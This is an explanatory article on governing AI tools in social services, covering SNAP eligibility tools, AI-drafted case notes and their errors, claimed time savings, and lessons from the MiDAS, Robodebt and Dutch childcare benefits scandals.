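# Governing AI in social services: case records, human review, escalation and appeal

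## What is AI used for in social services, and what is a governance framework?

Social services protect children from abuse and neglect, arrange care for adults who need help with daily life, and pay benefits such as food assistance. Agencies have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) software to draft meeting notes, answer staff questions about policy, score cases by risk, check applications and fill in forms. A governance framework is the set of rules, technical controls, assigned roles and remedies that determines what this software may do.

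According to *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper on social workers' role in AI, the technology has moved from pilot projects into everyday use in the US public systems where social workers practise. US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in 2025, and the Department of Health and Human Services reported more than any other. That count covers all federal work, so it is only a rough guide to AI use in local benefits offices. In England, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026) describes a slower start, with many care providers exploring the tools but not yet using any.

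### The caseworker and the case record

A caseworker is someone who handles individual cases, such as a social worker, an eligibility worker who processes benefit claims, or a benefits adviser. A client is a person or family who receives a service, applies for one, or is being investigated by one. This includes parents in child protection inquiries, who usually have not chosen to be involved.

Casework is largely conversation and paperwork. In WGCU's *They saw people losing food benefits* (2026), Nina Olivas, who oversees a San Diego call centre for people seeking benefits, describes callers who need help that same day, which her staff cannot always provide. The county processed over 830,000 more documents between January and October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, counting only those that came by post, about a third of the total. Louisiana's application for food assistance was 26 pages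 long when Lowrey (2022) examined it in *An Army of Coders Takes on the Time Tax*, and applicants had to supply paperwork or data in up to 13 categories, from pay stubs to baptismal certificates.

Caseworkers enter what they learn in the case record, the agency's official file on the client. In child protection, the record includes service plans, which outline the goals for a family, and casenotes, which hold the day-to-day detail. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports a study of both, done with a large Canadian child welfare agency. The researchers tested large language models (LLMs), AI systems that generate text from patterns learned in vast amounts of writing. The models could help trace themes across a case, but they could not correctly identify which notes were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases, because that takes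 a social worker's judgement.

Those readers may come much later. A caseworker who takes over in the third year first learns about the family from the file. A judge deciding whether a child can go home reads a history compiled from the notes, and an auditor compares a benefit payment with the income figures on file. None of them heard the original conversation. A wrong sentence may do no harm when a worker saves it, but other workers may then copy it from one assessment to the next until everyone treats it as fact. AI adds another source of wrong sentences, called hallucinations, which are statements an AI system produces that its source material does not support.

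### SNAP, the US food assistance programme

Many of the current American examples come from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), also known as food stamps, which helps people on low incomes buy groceries. The federal government has funded the benefits and the states administer them, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General Nessel Joins Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Illegal Demands* (2025). State employees, or county employees in places such as San Diego, handle the claims. WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) gives the cost as more than $100 billion a year. About 36 million people receive SNAP (Blake, *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, 2026).

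The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which became law in July 2025, widened work requirements, which gave caseworkers more hours of employment to document. It also tied part of each state's costs to its payment error rate, which measures the benefits it overpaid or underpaid. Most states with a rate of 6 per cent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost of benefits themselves. Blake reports that the national rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025. For a state that distributes $2 billion a year, a 10 per cent share would be $200 million, which helps explain why state officials are buying software that finds errors.

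Most payment errors are honest mistakes by staff or claimants, and the payment error rate leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly turned away. The American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan's *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026) argues that states therefore have a reason to err towards refusal. This argument does not show that any particular tool wrongly refuses people, but it does mean that a falling error rate is poor evidence that a tool treats clients well.

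### Five kinds of system

Transcription tools work closest to the case record. They record a conversation, or take in a recording, and produce a transcript, a summary or a draft form. In probation, a neighbouring service, British officials have tools that transcribe officers' conversations, according to Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*. Care providers also use generative AI to write care plans and assessments, though the Department of Health and Social Care cautions that evidence for truly personalised plans is limited. These tools may have no power to make decisions, but once a worker saves a draft, it becomes part of the case record that later decisions rely on.

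Policy question-answering tools work from program rules rather than from a client's case. In May 2026 Code for America (2026), a non-profit that builds technology for public services, announced the SNAP Policy Navigator with the AI company Anthropic. The tool connects Anthropic's chatbot Claude to federal regulations, state manuals and official policy directives through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data. If a caseworker asks how a change in a client's income affects benefits, for example, the Navigator answers in plain language, cites its sources and suggests next steps, according to GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026). Jana Rhyu of Code for America told GovExec that the tool clarifies policy for the worker, who still decides eligibility. Code for America promises accurate and reliable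 answers, but its announcement contains no test results.

Many question-answering tools rely on retrieval-augmented generation. As Perron, Goldkind and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human services organizations and the responsible integration of AI*, the software searches a store of verified documents for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which builds its answer from them. A worker can then trace the answer back to its source. Frontline staff at the US Social Security Administration use such a tool daily, and it links to the underlying policy, according to the agency's chief AI officer, Brian Peltier, in MeriTalk's *SSA AI Chief*. The link protects a client only if the worker opens it and the passage is still in force. These tools do not change the case record themselves, but they affect cases through what the worker believes the rule to be.

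Risk-scoring software uses data on many cases to give each one, or each suspected problem in it, a number or rank, which affects who gets attention. Nevada spent about $1 million on a system from the software company SAS that scores potential errors across the state's SNAP caseload, so that workers can start with the cases most likely to contain mistakes. SAS reported that the system helped staff find $130,000 in monthly overpayments in its first two months, and the state says it has caused no wrongful denials or delays. Blake relays both claims, which come from parties with a stake in the system. Child welfare agencies also give workers predictive scores, but the consequences differ because a high score may lead an investigator to visit a family.

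Agencies use AI to check individual cases for eligibility and fraud. Michigan's Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA, combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors or inconsistencies before staff approve a SNAP case. It flags discrepancies, but eligibility staff remain responsible for the decision, a department spokesperson said in States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that MiCARA had carried out 17,500 reviews in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) quotes him as saying that about 1,500 of those reviews identified more than $150,000 in potential errors, or roughly $100 a review. The amount of actual error is unclear because the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags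 a case wrongly.

An older Michigan system, MiDAS, shows why it matters what happens after a system flags a claim. The state's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in 2013. It treated discrepancies as fraud and sent people automated accusations, and within two years the agency had charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation. The state's Auditor General later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings, and 93 per cent involved no fraud, according to States Newsroom. MiCARA also searches for inconsistencies in claims, but the department says its flags go to a member of staff, whereas MiDAS could send claimants a demand for money directly.

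An agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software, such as filling in a form or updating a file. Nava Labs' *Form-Filling Assistant* is an open-source example that 20 public-facing staff in Riverside County, California, tried in 2026. The caseworker can watch as the agent looks up a client's details in the databases it can reach, opens a web browser on a remote computer, moves through a benefits website and types into the fields. It first scans the form and tells the worker which information is missing. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) reports that the agent then marks the fields it has filled and explains where the data came from. The worker corrects the form and approves it before submission. Oversight can be awkward in practice, because staff found that the running detail of the agent's work distracted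 them from the client, and Nava's team hid it behind an optional menu. Nava Labs (2026) has since announced the end of the pilot, in which caseworkers used the agent with real families.

An agent's permissions determine what it can change. Amy Gleason, who heads a federal technology office called the US DOGE Service, said in MeriTalk's *Gleason Envisions AI Agent-Assisted Government Services* that an agent with a member of the public's login can have all of that person's access, even if the person wanted help with only a few tasks. The same would be true of an agent with a caseworker's login, which may give access to hundreds of files.

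Knowing which model a tool runs on helps little in judging how dangerous the tool is. Nava's agent can run on models from several companies, including Anthropic, and the Policy Navigator also runs on Anthropic's Claude. The same model can thus explain a rule in one office and fill in an application in another. These uses differ in the data the model can reach, the actions it can take, and the people who check its work, all of which an agency can set.

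### The parts of a governance framework

Advocates see little evidence that states have set rules for AI with care, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Published advice tends to focus on choosing tools. Perron and colleagues, for instance, advise organisations to weigh each use by the sensitivity of the data, the professional oversight it requires and its possible effect on clients. This is a sound start, but a framework also has to cover what happens once the software is running. Its parts are easiest to follow in the order they apply to a case, such as that of a hypothetical mother who renews her SNAP benefits by telephone while a transcription tool drafts the caseworker's note.

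The agency defines permitted use before the call by listing the tasks each system may and may not perform. In this case, it might allow the system to summarize what the mother said about her income but forbid any comment on whether she sounded truthful.

The draft then reaches a write gate, a technical control that keeps AI output out of the case record until set conditions are met, usually approval by a named person. The term comes from software, where teams often require a second person to approve a change before it reaches a live system, and it is not yet standard in social work. Nava's approval step is similar, but it controls an application form rather than a case record. The Department of Health and Social Care tells care providers that a member of staff must review any AI-written care plan, but a busy worker can break that rule by accident. A write gate would keep an unapproved plan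 out of the file.

A gate works better if the text has a provenance label, which records whether AI produced a passage, from what source, and who approved it. Nava's marks on AI-filled fields show part of this information while the worker checks the form. In a case record, the label would have to stay attached for years so that a judge or a new caseworker could see it.

An AI tool's output should undergo human review before it takes effect. The reviewer checks the output and can change or reject it. Suppose the tool has recorded a mother's weekly wage as her monthly wage. The caseworker may catch the error, or may miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. When a worker decides against a system's recommended course of action, the decision is called an override. Workers need grounds for an override, so the ACLU of Michigan asked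 the state whether its staff can see the AI tool's reasoning or only its output.

Some events should stop routine processing. An escalation trigger is a defined event that sends a case to a particular person within a set time. If the mother mentions during the call that her partner has threatened the children, the threat is more urgent than the benefits renewal, and someone should call a child protection worker rather than just leave a summary in the file.

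Notice tells the client what the agency decided, why, and what part AI played, and an appeal lets her contest the decision. Both matter most after an adverse decision, which is one that denies, cuts or ends help, claims money back, or restricts a client's family life or liberty. Michigan tells SNAP applicants that it may verify their information through "data matching and review processes", but few people would guess from that phrase that AI is involved. With MiDAS, human review came only after the harm. According to the law professor Michele Gilman in States Newsroom, people could get a human to look at their case only by appealing to an administrative law judge, and even then nobody could explain the system's findings.

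To monitor the system across all cases, the agency samples outputs, counts errors and overrides, and checks whether mistakes fall more heavily on some clients, such as those who speak little English. Peltier argues for testing from the start and continuing to sample once a system is live, because agents can do things nobody expected. Someone also needs the authority to act on the results. If sampling shows that the transcription tool often confuses weekly and monthly wages, that person can take income calls off the list of permitted uses until the supplier fixes the error.

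## What do AI-drafted case notes save, and what do they get wrong?

In a British Association of Social Workers (BASW) survey, 350 social workers averaged 45 hours of work a week, with 29 on a computer or paperwork and 11 face to face with children and families, according to Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025). AI transcription tools are meant to reduce the time spent on recording. Much of the evidence on them concerns Magic Notes, made by the UK social enterprise Beam. By early 2025, 85 councils used it, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*. Beam claimed more than 100 in a later post for the trade body techUK (2025).

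Two studies collected social workers' own accounts of what goes wrong. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published *Scribe and prejudice?* in February 2026. Its researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises on social care law. Most of the interviewees were social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were senior managers and outside experts, as the institute's Oliver Bruff explained in a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

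The other study is older, and Beam commissioned it. Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research body, analysed usage and feedback from 91 staff in Swindon, Barnet and Camden in 2024, and interviewed 11 of them. The software has changed since, and one interviewee said even then that it "did use to" make more assumptions about clients.

### From the recording to the file

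In December 2025, Newcastle City Council published the steps its system follows. With the client's verbal consent, a worker records the conversation on a council device. The audio goes to Beam's servers, where a speech-recognition model from Deepgram turns it into text, with OpenAI's Whisper model as a fallback. An OpenAI language model then writes a summary. The worker edits the draft and pastes it into Eclipse, the council's case management system. Each step can add errors, and a mistake in the transcript can carry through to the summary and the case record.

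Research in Practice found that speech recognition works best in the most common languages and does worse with strong accents, technical terms and remarks that depend on cultural context. Councils can add social work vocabulary to some products, but that would not help with a client's accent. Bruff's interviewees also found misspelt names in their drafts, and sometimes the names of the wrong people.

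Beam, the supplier, reports 98 per cent transcription accuracy to Newcastle, but the figure does not come from an independent test. Newcastle does not explain what the 98 per cent counts. If it counts words, the transcript of an hour's talk at 150 words a minute would contain about 180 wrong ones. Most would be harmless, but a missing "not" could reverse the meaning of a sentence. The figure covers only the transcript, and the most alarming errors social workers describe appeared in the text a language model wrote from it.

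One worker in the Ada Lovelace study received a draft that described a person's suicidal thoughts, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The worker caught this and deleted it before the note reached the council's system. If it had gone in, the next caseworker might have planned visits around a suicide risk that did not exist, or asked the client about it. Procter and Zhydkov's interviewees described smaller inventions, such as assumptions about what a person needed or understood.

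A summary can also leave out what matters. Staff who tried Magic Notes in team meetings about several clients found that it missed information, which further editing in the tool did not recover. Bruff gives the example of a draft that includes remarks about the weather or someone's pets when the worker needed it to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing their child. Such a draft could omit the arguments without saying anything false. Some evidence also can't be heard. A Community Care reader who had been a social worker for 28 years listed mould, the smell of urine and a freezing flat among the things the software would not notice. A worker who starts from the AI's draft has to remember to add them.

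Next, the tool fits the summary to a template. Beam and the council agree on the instructions for the output, and Swindon had two templates of its own. If a template has a heading for each kind of need, the tool may write something under every heading, even those the conversation didn't cover. One of Procter and Zhydkov's interviewees complained that the output was "almost making professional judgements" about things nobody had said.

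Wording can mislead even when the facts are roughly right. A social worker told Bruff's team that the language her tool used about children was horrific, and she spent a lot of time correcting it. In a 2024 case from the Australian state of Victoria, a child protection worker drafted documents with ChatGPT, a general chatbot rather than a transcription tool. *AI is being used in social services* (Maitra, Sleep and colleagues, 2025) reports that the text called a doll that someone had used for sexual purposes an "age-appropriate toy". The phrase made evidence of possible abuse look like ordinary play. The state's information commissioner then banned generative AI in child protection.

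Bias in the wording is harder to catch because it may not show in any single note. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it generated and summarised case notes. A worker who reads a woman's summary has no matching man's summary to compare it with. The finding may not apply to the OpenAI model that Newcastle uses, but it is based on measurement rather than anecdotes, and a council could run the same kind of test on its own tool.

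The last step is to copy the text into the case file. Newcastle recognises a risk that a transcript could be lost or reach the wrong person. Beam deletes its data, including the audio, after at most 120 days, while the council keeps the case record for as long as the law requires. Deletion protects the client's privacy, but if a parent disputes a sentence in the note a year later, nobody can check it against the recording and she has only her memory to rely on.

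Later readers may not know that software drafted the note. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that managers there check that records are personal to the family and do not look like the work of AI. These checks should improve the notes, but they also make it harder to tell that AI was used. Bruff would rather make AI use easier for courts and other decision makers to identify.

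### What the interviews show about checking

Even the keenest users in the Ada Lovelace study had seen AI errors, but how carefully they checked the drafts varied enormously. Some spent two minutes looking for glaring mistakes, then pasted the draft into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and said they saved no time. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article with the same title as the report, the institute's associate director, Imogen Parker (2026), says checking takes anywhere from a few minutes to hours.

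The 39 interviewees were confident that they caught the mistakes in their own notes, and none reported letting one through. Some, however, had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' work. Both accounts could be accurate, since the interviewees were a small part of a large workforce. But workers cannot report errors they never noticed, so their confidence is weak evidence that their checking works.

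Councils also disagree about whether to use AI transcription for statutory work, meaning duties the law places on them, such as assessing an adult's need for care. Some in the study had banned it for this work, while others were keen to use it wherever they could. Morgan began his pilot in the adult support and protection team, partly because its work is statutory and complex and partly because it had many vacancies. Some police forces have banned the tools from meetings with social workers and children because they doubt the tools' accuracy. Where there are no rules, individual workers make their own. Some, for example, would not record a client with paranoia or schizophrenia because the device would cause distress.

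Councils mostly evaluated the tools for efficiency. Bruff attributes this to pressure on councils rather than carelessness. They bought the software because they were short of staff and money, so they had to show that it saved time, and many that wanted a fuller evaluation could not afford one. A few involved people with experience of care. Still, the institute called current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*. Parker adds that buyers have no detailed information on how competing tools compare for accuracy or bias. The institute wants central government to extend its own pilots, measure more than efficiency, and set up a centre to gather evidence on AI in public services.

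An interview study can show that a type of error happens and explain why people miss it, but it can't measure how often it happens. To measure that, someone would have to compare a random sample of notes with their recordings and count the inventions, omissions and distortions, including those the worker had missed. Bruff himself says it is difficult to know how often errors occur across the care system.

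The same count would be needed for notes that people write unaided, since they forget and mishear too. Parker acknowledges that AI notes, used responsibly, may turn out to be as good as or better than a stretched social worker's. A tired worker who writes up a visit three days later leaves things out, but is probably less likely than an AI tool to describe suicidal thoughts that nobody mentioned. A single score for each method would hide this difference in the kind of error.

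### How much time do the tools save?

British ministers still rely on a pilot from 2024. Between April and July that year, 19 social workers and one support officer in Swindon used Magic Notes in 184 meetings, including assessments of adults' needs under the Care Act 2014. According to Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024), the average time to write up an assessment fell from four hours to 90 minutes, and administrative time fell by 63 per cent.

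These look like the same finding, since a drop from 240 minutes to 90 is 62.5 per cent. If so, the headline describes time spent writing up assessments, not all of a social worker's paperwork. A 63 per cent cut in the 29 hours a week that BASW found would free 18 hours. Practitioners in a pilot with 20 children's services staff reported saving about 11, according to Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool*, and Morgan's team reported saving up to nine.

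Swindon measured its own pilot, using baseline time studies and surveys of practitioners, according to Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care*. Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* calls this an independent evaluation, although the council was Beam's partner in the trial and later signed a new six-month contract. Beam also writes that assessments had taken "up to" four hours to write up, whereas the council gave four hours as the average. If four hours was the maximum, the typical saving was smaller. Kent County Council's pilot of 29 practitioners had somewhat more outside scrutiny because, according to Beam, Unity Insights validated the evaluation.

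The published accounts of Swindon's trial include no comparison group and no separate figure for time spent checking drafts. The hour and a half may well include that time, because staff had to correct the draft before filing it. The accounts don't show how thoroughly they did so.

The assessment conversation also became shorter, falling from 90 minutes to 35. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) rounds this down to 30 minutes and presents it as a benefit. Presumably the conversation was shorter partly because workers no longer stopped to write. Morgan says staff in his area estimated that manual recording took 30 to 40 per cent of some complex meetings. Even at 40 per cent, removing it would cut a 90-minute conversation only to 54 minutes. The remaining 19-minute drop might reflect simpler cases, or workers might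 have asked less. One Community Care reader questioned how a 35-minute conversation could be an improvement, which is a fair question because the software is promoted as giving workers more time with people.

Regular users of an AI tool may save more time than other staff would, because people who find that it saves them time are the most likely to keep using it. Dumfries and Galloway trained 1,100 staff but let them choose whether to use the tool, and about 300 use it regularly. In the Ada Lovelace study, some social workers had halved the time they spent producing documents, while others occasionally saved two or three minutes.

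Research in Practice, which supports social care staff with evidence, was more cautious in its report for the Department for Education. It drew on 18 interviews, two focus groups of practitioners and managers, and discussions with councils, mostly in 2024. No children or families took part. It had favourable feedback on transcription but no measured saving. The only saving it quantified came from different software, a search tool in North Yorkshire that cut the time to find a safety plan from three minutes to ten seconds. Council staff told the researchers that transcription shifts the work from typing to checking, which can also take a long time.

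The report also questions where any saved time would go. Social workers already exceed their contracted hours, so Research in Practice expects they would probably work shorter weeks rather than see families more. That would be a real gain for staff, though not the one ministers advertise, and some of Bruff's interviewees were working roughly nine to five for the first time in years. BASW worries that employers will raise caseloads instead. Morgan ruled that out in his own service, but said some other areas had seen the freed time as a chance to do it.

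Suppliers respond to worries about accuracy by pointing out that the output is only a first draft, which a professional must check. Bruff heard this principle throughout his interviews with industry, and Newcastle tells its staff not to treat the output as final until they have reviewed it thoroughly. Social workers also accept this duty. But checking takes up some of the time the tool saves. A worker who compares every line with her memory of the visit may save no time, while one who skims for two minutes keeps nearly all of the saving but runs most of the risk of missing errors. A large saving in a pilot could therefore reflect good drafts or poor checking. To tell which, an evaluator would have to time the checking and count the errors left in the finished notes.

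### Is writing part of the thinking?

Even an accurate draft might have a drawback if a social worker works out what she thinks by writing the note. To write an assessment from scratch, she has to choose what matters, put events in order, notice that the father's account does not fit the school's, and commit to a view. In a fluent summary, those choices have already been made. Research in Practice heard concerns that AI could erode skill and critical thinking, especially among newly qualified staff. It also cites studies of other office workers in which AI raised the productivity of less experienced staff the most. If social work follows the same pattern, the people who save the most time will be those with the least practice at forming a judgement unaided.

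Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* argues that AI scribes, which draft medical notes from consultations, may affect how clinicians understand a patient as well as how quickly they finish the paperwork. AI-drafted case notes could likewise affect how social workers understand a family, though a child protection record has to serve more readers, over more years, than most consultation notes.

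Defenders of the tools can reply that the old way of working also left little time for reflection. In the BASW survey, 32 per cent of social workers spent no time on reflective practice in a week, and another 42 per cent spent less than an hour. Taking notes can also distract from listening. In Coram's *Kingston Council's integration of Magic Notes* (2025), co-written by the council and Beam, a senior social worker says the tool lets them keep eye contact and reflect critically during the conversation. One of Procter and Zhydkov's interviewees remembered a manager who spent about 90 per cent of supervision looking at a laptop.

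Typing made it harder for some disabled staff to think clearly on paper. A dyslexic worker in Swindon said that the tool stopped their thoughts getting stuck and reduced their anxiety. Another social worker, who has ADHD, dyslexia and arthritis, told the Turing researchers that an assessment could take a couple of days to get right. It now takes half the time or less. The worker talks to Magic Notes alone for about 20 minutes, going over what the client said and the worker's own reasoning, and then corrects the draft.

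This worker's method suggests that reflection does not depend on typing. The worker reasoned aloud first, and the software only arranged that reasoning. A colleague who records a visit and accepts the summary has skipped that stage, though the two notes might look much the same on file. Swindon's figures for time and satisfaction do not measure how often this happens. A better test would be to have workers explain a case without the file, and compare those who wrote the assessment with those who edited one. Another Turing interviewee refuses to paste in a full summary and call it an assessment, because making recommendations and judging what went unsaid are the social worker's job.

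## Which tasks can AI be given, and which decisions should people keep?

Before language models were widely used, governments in Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands used automated systems to pursue people for benefits they had supposedly claimed wrongly. Courts, auditors and public inquiries have since examined all three schemes in detail, so the schemes provide better evidence on automated decisions than most current pilots.

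### Three systems that accused the wrong people

In 2019, a federal appeals court let a group of claimants continue their lawsuit over MiDAS, the Michigan unemployment agency's system. The court described how MiDAS turned a mismatch between a claimant's report and an employer's into a finding of fraud. The software sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire and allowed ten days for a reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking after they found work. If the claimant did not reply, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. It also spread a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly across the weeks, so a person who worked for a month and then lost the job could appear to have drawn wages while unemployed. The penalty could reach four times the disputed benefits, plus interest, and the state took money from wages and tax refunds.

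The more than 40,000 people accused needed someone to examine the evidence before the state called them frauds. Some staff involvement was not enough to prevent frequent errors. When the agency reviewed its findings in 2017, it reported that about 85 per cent of those the software made alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those in which staff played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't measure exactly what the staff contributed. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could sue the state for damages, and in 2024 a judge approved a $20 million settlement, in addition to earlier refunds.

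Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and made a similar mistake with income from longer periods. The government took people's earnings from tax records, divided them evenly into fortnights, and compared the result with what each person had reported to the benefits agency at the time. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) calls this income averaging.

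Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims benefit for the other half, when she earns nothing. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. She correctly reports no earnings in the 13 fortnights on benefit, but the system compares each zero with the A$1,000 average and finds A$13,000 of apparently undeclared income. The resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, she would seem to have been overpaid A$425 each fortnight, or A$5,525 in all, although she owes nothing. The average also understates her pay in the fortnights she worked, but this doesn't offset the error because she claimed no benefit then.

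Income averaging gives the right answer only for people whose pay hardly changes. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* explains that it works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Its author had studied the method for the royal commission into robodebt.

Once the system found a mismatch, the person had to explain it, and if she could not supply enough information, the government determined that she owed money. The scheme looked for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, so some people would have needed payslips that were years old. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) records that the government unlawfully asserted at least A$1.763 billion in debts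 against about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The 2021 case also included people whose debts officials had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence. The judge treated their claims as a different matter and thought them weak. A tax-record mismatch could therefore be a reasonable prompt to ask for evidence, but the government had no legal basis for treating it as proof. Nobody used the power to stop the scheme, despite numerous tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging and legal advice that the practice was unlawful.

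The first settlement, in 2021, was worth A$112 million. After the royal commission uncovered new evidence, the court replaced it in June 2026 and approved another A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS. After a A$35 million commission for the company that funded the case, the average is roughly A$3,500 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and individually assessed payments from mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness because of the death of someone with a Robodebt. The judge wrote that many deaths connected to these debts had been documented.

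In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials made the decisions. The tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked claims afterwards. From 2013 it selected applications for inspection using a risk-scoring model that included nationality as a factor, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*. An official examined each selected file without knowing why the model had selected it. If a parent had missed a signature or failed to pay part of their own contribution, the authority often demanded the entire benefit back, which could mean tens of thousands of euros. Officials also pursued all the customers of childcare agencies they suspected, so not every case began with the model.

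The officials had no explanation of the score and could not match the penalty to the mistake. Until 2019 the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the state promised to pay each parent it recognised as a victim at least €30,000 and to cancel their public debts. By 2025 it had recognised more than 40,000 parents, many of whom were still waiting for decisions on their further losses.

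These failures did not require advanced AI. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* calls Robodebt "not technically an AI system". Its arithmetic was correct, but even a more capable model could not have worked out from the same tax totals alone which fortnights a person had earned the money in.

People can also make this kind of mistake without tax-record matching. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) describes an older Australian practice called income apportionment, in which the government used individual payslips but still attributed earnings to days outside the period the law permitted. The ombudsman found that officials believed their incorrect reading of the law. Robodebt's automation let the government raise such debts in bulk.

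If the Dutch authority had left nationality out of its model, its selection would have been less discriminatory, but the parents it selected would still have been told to repay the whole sum over small errors. An agency should therefore decide what a system may do to a client before it asks how accurate the system is.

### How to sort tasks by risk

Perron and colleagues argue that an organisation should ask what kinds of risk an AI use presents, whether it can manage those risks, and how, rather than dividing uses into safe and dangerous ones. They consider data sensitivity, oversight, the effect on clients, how soon an error would do harm, and whether staff can verify the output before then.

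They do not list reversibility separately, but Robodebt is a good reason to add it. The government could refund money years later, but it could not undo the hunger, the lost tenancies or the deaths in the meantime. People need less protection from a mistake that an agency can correct the same afternoon than from an equally large one that surfaces after a year.

The table applies these considerations to four tasks. Agencies will differ on some of the entries, but a manager who writes them down has to explain why a tool may do one task and not another.

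| Task | Likely harm from an error | Can the agency undo it? | Professional judgement | How to check | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a meeting | A false or missing statement influences later decisions | Yes, until other people rely on it | Some, to decide what matters | Compare with a recording or the worker's memory | Write a draft |
| Answer a policy question | The worker applies the wrong rule | Usually, with back payment | Little for a plain rule, more for exceptions | Open the cited rule | Inform the worker |
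| Cut a benefit | The client cannot pay for food or rent | The money, but not everything that followed | Some, to explain discrepancies and weigh hardship | Get pay records and ask the client | Point out a discrepancy |
| Recommend a child's removal | A child loses their family or stays in danger | Often not | A great deal | No known right answer at the time | Nothing beyond finding relevant records |

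Meeting summaries are hard to classify because their risk depends on the conversation being summarised. A summary of a team meeting about holiday cover is low-risk, but a summary of an interview with a frightened child is not, even if the same software writes both. Perron and colleagues treat summarising as a lower-risk task because the model works on existing text, which they say makes bias and invention less likely. They also suggest that success is easy to judge, since a summary "either captures the key points or misses them". The draft with invented suicidal thoughts and Gemma's uneven summaries of men and women suggest otherwise.

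A policy answer is the easiest of the four to check, if the worker opens the source. But an error in one can affect many more cases than an error in a case note usually does. If a tool misstates how to count a student's income, every worker who asks about it may apply the wrong rule. Each wrong answer may do little harm, but dozens of clients could lose money before anyone notices the pattern.

Cutting a benefit is easier to govern when the process is divided into steps. Software can quickly and accurately compare the wages a client reported with the employer's figures. If they differ, someone has to find out why. The employer may have reported a bonus late, or two people's records may have been mixed up. If the client did earn more, an official still has to apply the rules on hardship and choose a response. MiDAS went from the first step to the last with only a questionnaire in between.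 Perron and colleagues would rule out automated decisions on benefits eligibility, child welfare placements and clinical diagnoses unless people have meaningful oversight.

AI should not even recommend whether to remove a child from home. If the agency removes the child, it never learns what would have happened at home, so nobody can check the recommendation against a known answer. A recommendation to remove also puts pressure on the worker. If she leaves the child at home and the child is harmed, she will have to explain to every later inquiry why she ignored the advice. If she follows the advice and it was wrong, the mistake may never be discovered. An agency can avoid both problems by limiting AI to finding records for her to read.

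Some laws set their own risk categories. An agency would still need to sort the tools that no law singles out by risk, since much of the danger comes from how the agency uses them.

### What a model could and could not find in child welfare notes

Even finding records can take judgement. The Canadian study in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* began because managers at a child welfare agency thought some families stayed under its supervision longer than necessary. The agency wanted to know whether software could read its case notes and show how far each family had progressed.

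The researchers had 52,748 case notes on 720 families. The families' cases had all closed by June 2025, after being open for an average of 275 days. The researchers used BERTopic, a program that groups passages with similar meanings, to sort the notes and the families' service plans into topics. People then named the topics and combined them into broader themes such as parenting, custody, mental health and conflict. Finally, the researchers used Llama 3.1, a small language model from Meta that can run on an agency's own computers, to find those themes in individual notes.

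The results were plausible. In short cases, the notes focused more on the family's planned goals as closure approached. In the longest cases, new problems such as drug use or criminal charges came to dominate the notes, and the plan fell out of date. A supervisor could use this kind of analysis to spot a plan that needs rewriting. However, the researchers only spot-checked some of the model's theme labels and did not publish an error rate, so this half of the study is less tested than the other.

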